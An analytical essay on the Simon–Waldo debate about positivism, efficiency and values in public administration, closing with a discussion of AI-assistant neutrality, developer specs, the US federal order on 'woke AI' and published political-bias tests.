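A vote can't give authority to the voters who cast it. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in federal elections, and in 1971 they voted for it by a similar margin. Both referendums followed the rules in force. Anyone who thinks the men had no right to exclude women in 1959 needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result.

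Simon can avoid both versions of the charge if he does not claim to have justified democracy. A survey could test whether most Americans accept the authority of Congress, so the statement that they do is factual. The statement that they ought to accept it is a value statement, which on his theory no science can establish. Neither statement is a tautology, and he is free to adopt the second as a value premise of his own.

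But Simon did speak of a justification, and he seems to have thought that the limits of expertise supplied it. The argument would be:

1. There is no expert way of making value judgements.
2. So expertise gives nobody a better claim to make them.
3. So the people, or their representatives, should make them.

To get from the first two statements to the third, Simon needs a further premise, perhaps that people have an equal claim to a say when nobody has a better one. Without it, a hereditary king could accept the first two statements and add that his ministers therefore have no better claim than he has, and a town could accept them and choose its policies by drawing lots. Equality is one of the values by which Waldo defined democracy, so Simon's argument depends on part of Waldo's ethic. Even without that premise, Simon has shown that knowing more than the council about flood damage doesn't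 give an engineer the right to choose *w*.

Waldo's essay discusses one kind of authority that does come from knowledge, which Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, called the authority of function. Taylor wanted the right to direct a piece of work to depend on a person's function instead of on military-style rank. Waldo connected this idea with the old democratic demand for careers open to talent, and noted that Follett had used it to soften the chain of command. On Simon's account, this authority covers only the factual part of a decision. The person who knows most about bookkeeping may tell the hospital how to keep its accounts, but that knowledge does not entitle her to decide which ward should lose money.

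Waldo's own answer to the question of legitimacy was the axiom that in a democratic society only democracy can make authority legitimate. He and Simon therefore both let much the same people settle the values. But an axiom is assumed without proof, so Waldo's answer was no better supported than Simon's.

### The escalator

Waldo took the complaint further in his last footnote, which compares fact and value to body and soul. He wrote that positivists call it meaningless to ask whether a value is valid, yet agree that every decision depends partly on unproved value premises. When asked about them, he said, the positivist points to "an escalator that ascends and ascends but never arrives anywhere."

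The image describes a regress, in which each value needs another to justify it. For example, a council keeps its library open late on Saturdays so that people who work all day can borrow books, because it thinks education should be open to everyone. If asked why, a councillor may answer that citizens need education to govern themselves, and can then be asked why they should govern themselves. The reasons may go on forever, turn back in a circle, or stop at a value for which the councillor has no further reason.

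Ancient Greek sceptics used the same argument against beliefs of every kind, so it applies to facts as well as values. The clerk believes that her office settled 1,000 claims because she read it in a register. She trusts the register because a colleague checks it, and she must have some reason to trust the colleague. Positivists wanted to end such chains of reasons with observation, since anyone who doubts the register can count the files. But counting cannot settle whether citizens should govern themselves, which is why positivists treated values differently from facts.

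Waldo's escalator image is also slightly unfair to Simon. In Simon's account, a man who keeps asking what each purpose is for eventually reaches something he wants for its own sake, though he has no proof that he should want it. Waldo's real complaint must be that this stopping place is arbitrary, since another man may stop somewhere else.

The simplest place to stop justifying one's values is at a basic commitment, and Simon apparently stopped there. When he refused Waldo's compliment that he had drawn good conclusions from bad premises, he wrote that "in my system of personal values" a scientist should not be flattered by it. He plainly held this value firmly, though he offered no proof of it. Other people can still argue with someone's commitments by showing that two of them conflict, or that one has results she had not expected. Neither argument works against a fascist who knows the facts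 and is consistent. A democrat can vote against him, and fight him if necessary, but she can't show that he has made a mistake.

Theorists who appeal to consent say that the council may settle values because the citizens have agreed to let it. Most citizens never made such an agreement, so these theorists often say that people consent by staying in the country. David Hume objected in 1748 that, by this reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep would consent to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Even when people have consented, the theory also needs the premise that they ought to keep their agreements, and one can ask what justifies that premise.

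The regress would also stop if people could know moral truths. Someone who knows that persons are ends can tell the fascist he is wrong, but she then has to explain how she knows it and why other careful people disagree. *Expert Leadership and Democratic Administration* (1950) treats ends as an indispensable subject for social science, whether researchers infer them from behaviour or study them by inquiry or introspection. But behaviour shows what people pursue, which may not be what they ought to pursue. When two people look inward and find different ends, they cannot tell by introspection which of them is right.

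Waldo's ethic is open to the same regress. In March he had attacked those who tolerate some democracy because "we 'believe' in it", putting the verb in inverted commas as though belief were a poor basis. Yet at the start of the same essay he recommended the new theories as attempts to adapt "an ethic in which we believe" to the modern world. He had no better proof than the people he attacked, though he could fairly say that they put democracy second to efficiency and he put it first.

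Waldo could have given the positivists a stronger answer. He placed Kant's imperative at the core of democracy, and Kant argued that reason requires every rational being to accept that imperative. If Waldo had defended this argument, his reply would not have depended on what Americans happen to believe. He used only the imperative, which without the argument is a basic commitment like Simon's.

By 1955 Waldo was describing this difficulty himself. In a passage that Dubnick quotes, he wrote that social scientists carry inherited "baggage of moral beliefs" whose original philosophical foundations have disappeared, and that no new philosophy has won general acceptance. He concluded that they live in two worlds, one of facts and one of values, with nothing to connect them. He knew that a positivist would call this a pseudo-problem, since nobody should expect facts to justify values.

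The political scientist Robert Dahl had already suggested a practical response in *The Science of Public Administration* (1947), where he wrote that much could be gained by replacing the "clandestine smuggling" of moral values into social science with "open and honest commerce". Declaring a value does not justify it, but readers who reject it can then see where they disagree. Waldo and Simon could both have accepted this practice without first settling whether values can be true.

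### Whether positivism weakens democracy

Waldo also worried about the effects of these ideas. He wrote in March that to make efficiency central and merely tolerate democracy was to "poison the taproot of American society." Simon's reply mocked theorists who feared "the termitic borings of positivism" and told them that positivists would probably welcome them as allies if they learned to argue in logical terms. The two men were mixing a claim about logic, a claim about positivists and a claim about society, each of which needs different evidence.

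The logical claim is that positivism cannot prove that democracy is right. Positivists agree, and no survey or experiment bears on the claim. A critic could refute it only by deriving "people ought to govern themselves" from logic and observation alone. But positivism cannot prove that dictatorship is right either, so the claim does not show that positivism favours democracy's enemies. To make the claim an objection to positivism in particular, Waldo would have needed another philosophy that could prove democracy right.

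The claim that positivists care less than other people about democracy doesn't follow from the first claim. Parents who can't prove that anyone ought to love their children usually love them anyway. To test the claim about positivists, a historian would have to compare them with similar scholars who believed in moral truths, and find out what each group did and risked when democracy was in danger. The few available cases count against the claim. Simon's teachers at Chicago were New Deal reformers. Carnap recalled in 1963 that everyone in the Vienna Circle had cared about social and political progress, and that most of them were socialists, though they liked to keep their philosophy separate from their politics. But such recollections are weak evidence without a comparison group, and not all socialists are democrats.

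Simon may have been answering this claim when he made a remark about the rack. In a footnote excusing his own purple prose, Waldo took comfort in "Professor Simon's offer to break a positivist on the rack to witness his Truth", and added, "Or perhaps he really means it." Martyrs bear witness under torture, so Simon may have meant that a positivist would suffer for his convictions as readily as anyone else. But torturers also used the rack to extract confessions, so he may have been joking about making the positivist talk. Waldo's paraphrase fits either reading and shows only that he took the offer as a flourish. The remark is not evidence of how much positivists cared about democracy.

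The claim about society is that teaching positivism weakens people's commitment to democracy. This could be true even if every positivist were a devoted democrat, because a professor may keep his own convictions while his students conclude that democracy is a matter of taste. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning students to courses that do or don't teach positivism, then checking years later whether they vote and defend the rights of people they dislike.

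Waldo had no evidence of this kind. He had blamed some of the country's inertia on the habit of keeping democracy out of working hours, but that habit came from business and the older orthodoxy, and American managers had it long before Carnap's work could have influenced them. He also acknowledged that many causes had weakened Western enthusiasm for democracy.

A quicker test could check one of the claim's assumptions, that people are less willing to act on values they think nobody can justify. Before asking for donations to help people register to vote, a canvasser could suggest to some passers-by that certain things are simply right or wrong, suggest to others that moral questions have no true answers, and say nothing about morality to the rest. If the first group gave more than the second, she would still have to compare both with the third, because belief in moral truth might increase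 giving even if doubt did not reduce it. Even a clear result would be limited evidence about lasting commitment to democracy, because the test would measure only a single donation.

Scholars disagree even about positivism's effect on their own field. Peter Cruise's *Are proverbs really so bad?* (1997) describes it as the unifying outlook of American public administration since the 1950s, and reports the complaint that it forced scholars to ignore questions of value that matter to government. Dubnick thinks that Waldo won over the field and that its leading theorists spent the next half-century defending it against positivism. If Cruise is right, positivism was at its strongest when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which finally protected the vote of black citizens in the South. This doesn't show that positivism did no harm, because too much else was happening, but it counts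 against the view that positivism had weakened the country's commitment to democracy.

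## The charge of loose reasoning and later verdicts

Besides criticizing the missing definitions and unsystematic premises, Simon complained in June, in passages that Dubnick quotes, that Waldo's propositions seemed to "skip from philosophy to psychology to history and back". He also complained that political theorists like Waldo decorated their prose with "assertion, invective, and metaphor", which he sometimes found pleasing but seldom convincing. He added that the reasoning political theorists tolerate would fail an elementary logic course, "Aristotelian or symbolic".

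### What Waldo defined

Simon was wrong about the most important term, "democracy". Waldo spent the opening section of the March essay on its meaning. He thought the definition mattered because the new theories rejected old meanings, proposed several others and were probably to some extent irreconcilable. He then chose the broad reading and defended it in his first footnote.

But Waldo gave two accounts of the broad reading and did not choose between them. One is liberty, equality and fraternity, whose meanings he admitted could vary and even conflict. The other is Kant's imperative to treat people as ends. Suppose a hospital director explains every change to her staff, asks for their consent and keeps her promises, but earns forty times what the accounts clerk earns. She may well treat the clerk as an end, though hardly as an equal, so Waldo's definition does not settle whether her hospital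 is democratic.

Waldo defines none of the other three terms in his history of administration, his 47 footnotes or his attack on page 97.

| Term | What Waldo offers | What readers have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | A history of who valued it and who came to doubt it | Whether it means Simon's criterion or centralised, businesslike government |
| Value | Examples, such as liberty and equality | Whether any preference counts as a value |
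| Science | Fries's account of its aims, and the word itself in quotation marks on page 97 | What a subject would need in order to be a science |

Waldo's essay doesn't define efficiency, and this affects its argument. On page 97, as Dubnick quotes it, Waldo names two ideas that obstruct democratic theory: that efficiency is neutral between values, and, "still worse", that it is antithetical to democracy. The word probably means something different in each. Simon's criterion of efficiency leaves a council free to insist on hearings, so it can hardly be hostile to democracy in itself. People who thought efficiency and democracy were opposed usually took efficiency to mean orders from the top and few interruptions from voters. Waldo had explained the word better in *The Administrative State*, and Simon was entitled to expect that explanation in the essay as well.

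"Value" is similarly ambiguous in footnote 40, where Waldo says that choosing between alternatives introduces values. This is true if any preference is a value, but then even a clerk who takes a blue folder instead of a green one introduces values, and such choices pose no problem for a science of administration. If "value" means something ethical or political, such as equality, Waldo's claim would be a more serious objection to Simon, but the clerk's choice is a counterexample to it. Many official decisions do involve values in this stronger sense, but Waldo would have to show this by examining the decisions.

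### Order, subject and metaphor

Simon's objection about unsystematic premises fits the body of the essay better than its footnotes. In the first footnote, Waldo numbers his points and says how the last depends on the others. Footnote 40 gives two premises and a conclusion in a few lines. The charge of nihilism, by contrast, is a single sentence that omits the false step on which it depends. Simon could have supplied that step and refuted the charge, but he said instead that he could not reconstruct Waldo's arguments.

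Simon also objected to changes of subject, though these can be legitimate. *Administrative Behavior* itself moves from logic to psychology. In one footnote, Waldo mentions psychologists who trace people's attitudes to superiors back to family life, and he reasonably suggests that his theory may have to reach beyond the office. A change of subject does harm when a writer uses evidence about one question to answer another without supplying the step between them. Waldo does this when he says that efficiency is connected with the politics–administration dichotomy both logically and historically. The same reformers taught both doctrines, but this historical link does not mean that someone who gives up the dichotomy has to give up efficiency too. Simon had rejected the dichotomy and kept efficiency without contradicting himself.

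Waldo also accepted that centralisation might still have some historical use. He compared it to the Tudor monarchs' concentration of power, which he thought had to happen before that power could be put under a constitution in the Stuart period. A single English example can't show that a country must concentrate power before it can limit it.

The metaphors vary in quality. Waldo's remark about poisoning the "taproot" of American society rests on the literal claim that American institutions depend on people valuing democracy for its own sake, and that putting efficiency first weakens this commitment. But the metaphor also suggests that society depends on a single belief and that the damage will be hidden and fatal. Waldo argued for none of this, so Simon's complaint is fair here. Someone who thinks that American government also depends on its courts, its federal structure and general prosperity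 could accept the literal claim and still expect the country to survive.

The charge of loose reasoning is less fair when applied to Waldo's remark about foxes and chickens. Stated literally, the remark means that an agency does not become more democratic by letting a group make decisions about people whom the group profits from exploiting. This literal version keeps everything important in the metaphor, and Selznick's study of the TVA supports the claim.

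Waldo judged other writers by much the same standard that Simon applied to him. In another footnote, Waldo said he had left out writings on industrial democracy, many of them socialist, partly because their administrative proposals were too "loose-textured and naive" to take seriously, though he gave no examples.

### Simon by his own standard

Simon had refused Waldo's compliment because, as Dubnick quotes him, a scientist should not feel flattered to hear that his conclusions are good "but do not follow from his premises". He is right, since a surveyor who gets the correct height of a hill because two of her errors cancel out has no reason to be proud of her survey.

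But Waldo's claim was slightly different. He wrote that Simon made his contributions when he "worked free" of the methodology he had asserted. A methodology is a view about how to do research, and it need not be a premise of the research itself. For example, the argument in Simon's article on the proverbs of administration depends on what the principles of administration recommend, and someone who rejects logical positivism can accept every step. Simon could therefore have reached good conclusions by valid reasoning and still have been wrong about the philosophy of science. This is a more interesting criticism than the one he answered, but Waldo weakened it by not naming any contribution he had in mind.

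Simon's prose also had some of the faults he listed. In the passages that Dubnick quotes, the search for truth is full of "logical booby traps", political theorists raise a "battle cry", and positivism bores into democracy like a termite. Simon also drew a conclusion about "most other theorists", though Waldo was the only theorist he discussed. The habits of a profession are a factual matter, which a researcher could investigate by sampling articles and counting how many define their terms. Simon was more careful about his allies, saying only that most of the positivists and empiricists he knew would probably welcome theorists who learned modern logic.

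Simon's standard was also too narrow. A course in elementary logic teaches students to tell whether a conclusion must be true if the premises are. Much good reasoning does not meet that test. Selznick's evidence made it likely that the TVA had struck a bargain with powerful local interests, but it did not exclude every other explanation. Most of Simon's own claims about behaviour in organisations rested on similar evidence. His request for definitions was more justified, because readers need them to judge evidence as well as to check a proof.

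Waldo answered the complaint about style by admitting to purple prose and pointing to Simon's. Both writers could have been careless, so this does not excuse Waldo, but it counts against treating metaphor as proof of bad reasoning. Simon would hardly have accepted that conclusion about his own reply. Two pages later, Waldo was using metaphors again, including body and soul and the escalator.

Four decades later Simon made a similar complaint much better. Theodore Lowi, as president of the American Political Science Association, had given an address criticising the influence of economics and behavioural research on the discipline, and the two men argued about it in print. Simon's *Reply to the Letter Professor Lowi Kindly Wrote Me* makes five numbered points in less than a page. Lowi had claimed to have read every word Simon wrote, so Simon asked whether that included his textbook *Public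 Administration*, which had the administrator's role in making policy as one of its three main themes. Lowi had also charged that political scientists neglected the political game, and Simon replied that he and others had lobbied to get social science into the budget of the National Science Foundation. He ended by saying that he valued history based on "supportable facts" more than hypotheses offered for their shock value. Lowi could check each of these points, whereas Waldo had no way to check a remark about most theorists.

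### Storing and Harmon

Herbert Storing, who came from Simon's old department at Chicago, criticized Simon more thoroughly than Waldo had. His long essay on Simon appeared in *Essays on the Scientific Study of Politics* (1962), a collection by followers of the philosopher Leo Strauss. Strauss held that nobody can describe political life properly without judging it. Storing argued that the separation of facts from values fails in Simon's own texts, because Simon kept relying on the ordinary understanding of administration that his science was supposed to replace.

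Simon's example of the fire chief gives Storing's criticism some support. Simon expected readers to see at once that a chief who builds parks instead of fire stations is doing his job badly, and they see it because they already know what a fire department is for. But using a judgement to choose a subject doesn't make every later statement about the subject a judgement. A doctor uses an everyday idea of illness to decide what to study, and her finding that a fever lasts five days is still true or false. Rudner had set aside arguments about the choice of problems for much the same reason. Storing's criticism is strongest against Simon's definition of good administration, because the ordinary meaning of "good" is hard to exclude from it.

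Michael Harmon returned to the exchange in *The Simon/Waldo Debate: A Review and Update* (1989). He had long argued that theorists of administration should start from people's actions and dealings with each other, and that Simon was wrong to start from decisions. In Simon's scheme, a person draws a decision from premises and then acts on it. Harmon thought people often find out what they value as they act. On this view, Waldo conceded too much in footnote 40, because he accepted Simon's definition of a decision and disputed only what goes into one.

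A librarian might let one late reader stay past six, do the same the next Saturday, and realise after a month that she cares about readers who work all day. Simon's scheme describes this badly, since she did not begin with the value and work out what to do. But when the library board asks her to justify the late closing, she can still separate the number of people who come from the reasons they matter. Harmon's point is therefore a stronger objection to Simon's account of how people come to act than to using his distinction to examine what they did.

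### Who won the field

Dubnick is concerned more with what happened to the field than with whose argument was sound, and he concludes that both men won. Simon's programme became a separate discipline, administrative science. Its central journal, the *Administrative Science Quarterly*, at first drew subscribers from public administration as well as sociology and management, but by the 1960s the discipline belonged mainly to scholars of business and organisations. Waldo won over those who stayed in public administration. In 1968, when he edited the *Public Administration Review*, he proposed that the field should try to act as a profession "without actually being one". He compared it to medicine, which draws on many sciences and has no single theory but has a broad social purpose. Dubnick thinks Waldo wrote this as the victor in his debate with Simon, though an unenthusiastic one.

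The evidence that Waldo's arguments caused this outcome is weak, and some of Dubnick's own history suggests other causes. Practitioners and researchers outside the universities were the main force behind the American Society for Public Administration. They helped to found it about forty years after most of the other social sciences had formed their associations, and they wanted close links between scholars and government offices before Simon or Waldo had published the books that made them famous. *Exorcising Our Demons* (McDonald, 2018), a commentary published with Dubnick's article, goes back further, to the New York Bureau of Municipal Research, which began in 1905. The Bureau opened a training school in 1911, where students learned theories of good government and practised applying them. People in a field with these origins might well have chosen to train officials even if Waldo had never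 written about Simon. Many students also wanted government jobs, so universities had an obvious reason to prepare them.

Waldo won the field's loyalty but did not get the theory he wanted. Dubnick quotes Todd La Porte's chapter in a 1971 volume from a conference Waldo had sponsored. La Porte complained that public administration suffered from outdated models and "normative aridity", by which he meant that its scholars had little worthwhile to say about values. La Porte shared Waldo's concerns, and he was writing nearly twenty years after Waldo had asked for a theory of democratic administration.

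More recent readers disagree about where the field stands. Feiock (2018), in *Commentary on Demons, Spirits, and Elephants*, sees much more agreement that public administration is a social science than when Dubnick first presented his argument in 1999. He cites the rise of behavioural public administration and the wide use of experiments, which he says would have been unthinkable then. McDonald thinks matters have become worse, with researchers and advocates of practice withdrawing from each other. Like Waldo in 1968, he compares the field to medicine, but he concludes that public administration can be both a profession and a science, because medical schools train physicians and research scientists side by side.

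Neither commentator is detached. McDonald first read Dubnick's paper in Feiock's course, and both men assign it to their own students. Feiock has the better evidence, since the spread of a research method is easier to observe than a mood, but scholars can adopt experiments and still disagree about the purpose of experiments. If he is right, Simon's kind of research has gained ground in the field that Dubnick says Waldo won, though this doesn't affect the merits of the 1952 arguments.

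A reputation can also last for decades without anyone checking whether it is deserved. Georgiou (2013) collects later scholars' verdicts on Simon's attack on the principles of administration. Mie Augier and James March wrote that it consigned them to "an intellectual purgatory", and Dubnick himself credited Simon with pointing to fundamental flaws. Yet some of Simon's criticisms did not fit what Gulick had written. Simon's Nobel Prize is also a poor guide to the exchange with Waldo, because it was for research on how people make decisions in economic organisations, which an economist can use without having any view on whether values can be true.

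Simon's demand for rigour may have had more effect than his philosophy. *Are proverbs really so bad?* concludes that the positivist attack weakened public administration at first but eventually led its scholars and practitioners to demand higher standards of research. A scholar can meet those standards and still agree with Waldo that the field should study values, provided she defines the term.

### Second thoughts

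Both men later softened what they had said. In the 1984 edition of *The Administrative State*, Waldo admitted that he had known little of logical positivism in the 1940s. This concedes part of what Simon had asked for in 1952, when he advised political theorists to learn enough modern logic to meet the positivists "on their own ground".

The admission does not refute his objections, because a person can know little about a doctrine and still be right that it leaves something out. Dubnick quotes Waldo as writing in the same edition that he still accepted the limits he had learned from Northrop on applying the methods of physical science to human affairs.

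When the American Society for Public Administration gave Simon its Dwight Waldo Award in 1995, he said there had been "no real conflict" between his vision and Waldo's. He said each had wanted to draw attention to the problem he thought most urgent, and they had exchanged some "rather purple prose" with the enthusiasm of the young, without harming their friendship. He thought public administration had absorbed both revolutions. Dubnick calls the remark well intended but does not believe it, because the field's leading theorists had mostly used Simon's work as something to argue against.

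Simon had reason to be generous when accepting a prize named after his old opponent, but he was largely right about the logic. Both men held that every decision needs a value premise and that efficiency depends on a purpose. Different priorities explain why Simon studied how officials decide while Waldo studied what they assume. They do not explain the dispute over efficiency, or why Simon still recommended, two years before the award, that political scientists separate their work as scientists from their role as citizens. Waldo had said in 1955 that this separation gave the social scientist "a split personality".

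## An AI assistant that says it only supplies facts

Simon advised social scientists to keep their factual work apart from their views as citizens. Some developers now train AI assistants with a similar aim. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer written requests. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it rewards its assistant, Claude, in training for answers that fit certain traits, one of which includes the words "my role is to inform, not to guide personal development". The company calls this training experimental.

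Waldo and Simon did not discuss such assistants in 1952, so any application of their arguments to AI is an inference.

In Simon's terms, an assistant offers a purely factual service if the user supplies every value premise of a decision and the assistant supplies only factual ones. Someone might defend relying on such a service as follows:

1. Every decision rests on factual premises and value premises.
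2. The user supplies all the value premises.
3. The assistant supplies only factual premises.
4. So no values of the assistant or its developer affect the decision.

Waldo and Simon both accepted the first premise. Rudner's argument from inductive risk casts doubt on the third. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an assistant that makes only true statements could still favour one side by leaving others out. But the second premise probably fails most often. People seldom state everything they want, so an assistant that gives them a definite answer has filled in the rest.

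### Two libraries

Suppose a city council has to close one of two branch libraries, and closing either would save the same amount. A council officer asks an assistant which closure would do the least harm, and gives it these figures:

| Branch | Visits a year | Users with no other library in reach |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40,000 | 500 |
| Y | 30,000 | 3,000 |

The assistant will recommend closing Y if it measures harm by visits, since Y has fewer, and X if it measures harm by people cut off from any library. Both answers follow from the figures. The officer asked for the least harm without specifying what counts as harm, and until someone does, the assistant can't give an answer that is both neutral and useful. Simon's efficiency criterion has the same problem when nobody has specified the output.

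Even "visits" is ambiguous. An assistant that compares the two totals assumes that every visit to a closed branch is lost, though people who can reach another library may go there instead. If they all do, and each person who is cut off used to visit eight times a year, closing X loses 4,000 visits and closing Y loses 24,000. The assistant should then recommend closing X on either measure. Whether people switch libraries is a factual question that the council could check against its records of earlier closures, but the officer will not think to check if the assistant gives only its recommendation.

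The phrase "in reach" combines a fact with a standard, like the inspector's report that an office is overstaffed. Someone had to decide how long a journey is reasonable. Half an hour by bus may suit a student but not a father with two small children. If the officer copied the figures from a planning report, the assistant uses the planners' standard, which no one on the council has considered.

The assistant also affects which options the council considers. Suppose that opening each branch on alternate days would save as much as closing one. The officer asked only about closures, perhaps because the council has already rejected shorter hours or because nobody thought of them. Mentioning the idea may reopen a question that the council has settled, but leaving it out may let the council believe that it has to take a branch away from some residents.

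Finally, the assistant may have to make a forecast. Suppose the county is planning a bus route that would bring all 3,000 isolated users of Y within reach of another library, and the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that the route will open. If the council wants to cut off as few people as possible, it should compare the expected numbers. Closing Y would cut off an expected 900 people (30 per cent of 3,000), while closing X would cut off 500 whether or not the route opens. By the threshold rule for acting on uncertain claims, the council should close Y only if the chance that the route will open is above five-sixths, or about 83 per cent. An assistant that writes "a new bus route will connect these users to another library" has treated 70 per cent as certain enough, and has made closing Y look harmless. It could avoid this by reporting the probability, as Jeffrey advised scientists to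 do.

### Stating the missing premise

Simon's distinction allows the same remedy here as in the claims office, which is to state the missing value premise and show how the answer changes with it. Let each lost visit count as one unit of harm, and let cutting a person off from libraries count as *k* further units. For simplicity, suppose that there is no bus and that every visit to a closed branch is lost. Closing X then does 40,000 + 500*k* units of harm, while closing Y does 30,000 + 3,000*k*. Closing X does less harm when

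40,000 + 500*k* < 30,000 + 3,000*k*,

that is, when 10,000 < 2,500*k*, or *k* > 4.

So the assistant can tell the officer to close X if cutting one person off is worse than losing four more visits, and to close Y if it is less bad. The council can debate that comparison without knowing statistics, and the assistant can repeat the calculation in seconds for any weight a councillor proposes.

The remedy is incomplete because closing a library can cause many more kinds of harm than the two the assistant's answer mentions. Children may do their homework at X because their homes are crowded, and Y may be in a district that lost its clinic last year. A list of thirty such considerations would be accurate but of little use to a busy council, so the assistant has to select a few. Selecting them requires some standard for which harms are important, and that standard is another value premise.

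A single weight also cannot represent the view that every resident is entitled to a library within reach, just as a sum of hearings could not represent what the claims office owed each claimant. The assistant could instead offer a rule, such as keeping open whichever branch leaves the fewest people without a library, but it would have to do so without being asked.

An assistant can also follow its user's values faithfully when the user has no right to impose them on other people. If the officer tells it to set *k* at 2, it can recommend closing Y, and the officer has supplied the value premise, as a purely factual service requires. But the council has not voted on the figure, and on Simon's account a democratic procedure should settle it.

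Few users would tolerate an assistant that listed value premises in reply to every request. Someone who asks for a quick soup recipe does not want to discuss how to weigh her time against taste. The assistant therefore needs a default for when to ask, when to state its assumptions and when to just answer. Its developer either chooses that default or leaves it to training.

### What developers and the US government mean by neutrality

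OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its defaults in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how a model should choose between conflicting instructions. Some safety rules are fixed. Within them, developers (the businesses that build products on the model) and users can change most of its behaviour. They can override the default of objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two related rules from an earlier version, which told the model to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum.

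OpenAI illustrates its approach with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI's rules require the model to write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. The model supplies the means to an end the user has chosen, much as Simon's official carries out objectives that a council has set. This parallel is an inference. OpenAI's stated reason is that if it trained models to obey only the instructions they judged good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

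But OpenAI writes that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that intelligence alone does not settle ethical trade-offs. Simon held much the same view of expertise. A more capable assistant might forecast visits to the two libraries more accurately, but better forecasts would not show that visits are the right thing to count.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, describes the character and behaviour the company intends for its assistant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives. Claude therefore has to judge whether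 a consensus exists, and people on opposite sides of a dispute often disagree about that too.

In the library case, several of the constitution's rules on honesty require Claude to do more than supply accurate facts. Claude should volunteer information that it reasonably concludes a user would want, which favours mentioning alternate-day opening. It should not convey more confidence than it has, so it should report the 70 per cent chance of a bus. It should also avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis, which an answer that gave only the number of visits could do even if the figure were correct. Anthropic also admits that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions", and says it aims for value judgements that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with.

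In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which sets two principles for the models the American government buys. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, quotes the principles and tells agencies how to apply them in a December memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

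The exception for accessible judgements looks much like the remedy drawn from Simon, though this is again an inference. It lets an assistant apply a value that the user supplied or can easily see, so an answer that states the choice of *k* would appear to satisfy the order. But the prohibition covers only what developers do intentionally. An assistant might count visits merely because its training text contains more statistics on visits than on journey times. The neutrality principle would not forbid that preference, because nobody would have encoded it on purpose. Waldo worried about this kind of unnoticed value in writing on efficiency.

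The order also identifies some views as ideological. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases and agendas that the government should not buy. The order does not bind city councils, but a federal agency might have to choose between two field offices as the council chooses between libraries. Counting the people left without an office reflects a concern for equal access, and counting visits reflects a concern for getting the most use from the budget. An agency that treated only the first concern as ideological would repeat the mistake Waldo found in the orthodoxy. The two principles do not require this reading, however, and an agency could ask for both measures.

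The memorandum requires every new federal request or order for a language model to include terms on the two principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its guidance in May. Vendors must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency may also ask how the model responds when information is incomplete or "subject to individual interpretation". That would be a good question to ask about the libraries. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

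Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms. It suggests that agencies ask for tests "conducted by the vendor" but does not require an outside test, and it directs them to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

### The developers' tests and an independent study

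OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, and all the results are self-reported. Both companies had a commercial reason to look neutral, since the order affected what they could sell to the government. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from American party platforms and from cultural disputes such as those over parenting, and worded each question in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded the answers for five faults:

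- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier ones. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal wording pulled them further from objectivity than strongly conservative wording did. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than one ChatGPT answer in 10,000 shows any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

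OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the Model Spec's standard of objectivity and used them to develop the grading. The test measures how closely the models meet OpenAI's idea of objectivity, so someone with a different idea could accept every score and still find the models' answers biased. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score a perfect zero.

Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, for example an argument for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model lost marks if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

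| Model | Even-handedness score | Standing instructions during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

The last column matters because the instructions a company gives a model before each conversation can change its behaviour considerably. Claude was instructed to be even-handed and GPT-5 was given no instructions, which may partly explain the gap between them. Anthropic acknowledges that differences in set-up could have affected the results. It also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did in 46 per cent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4.

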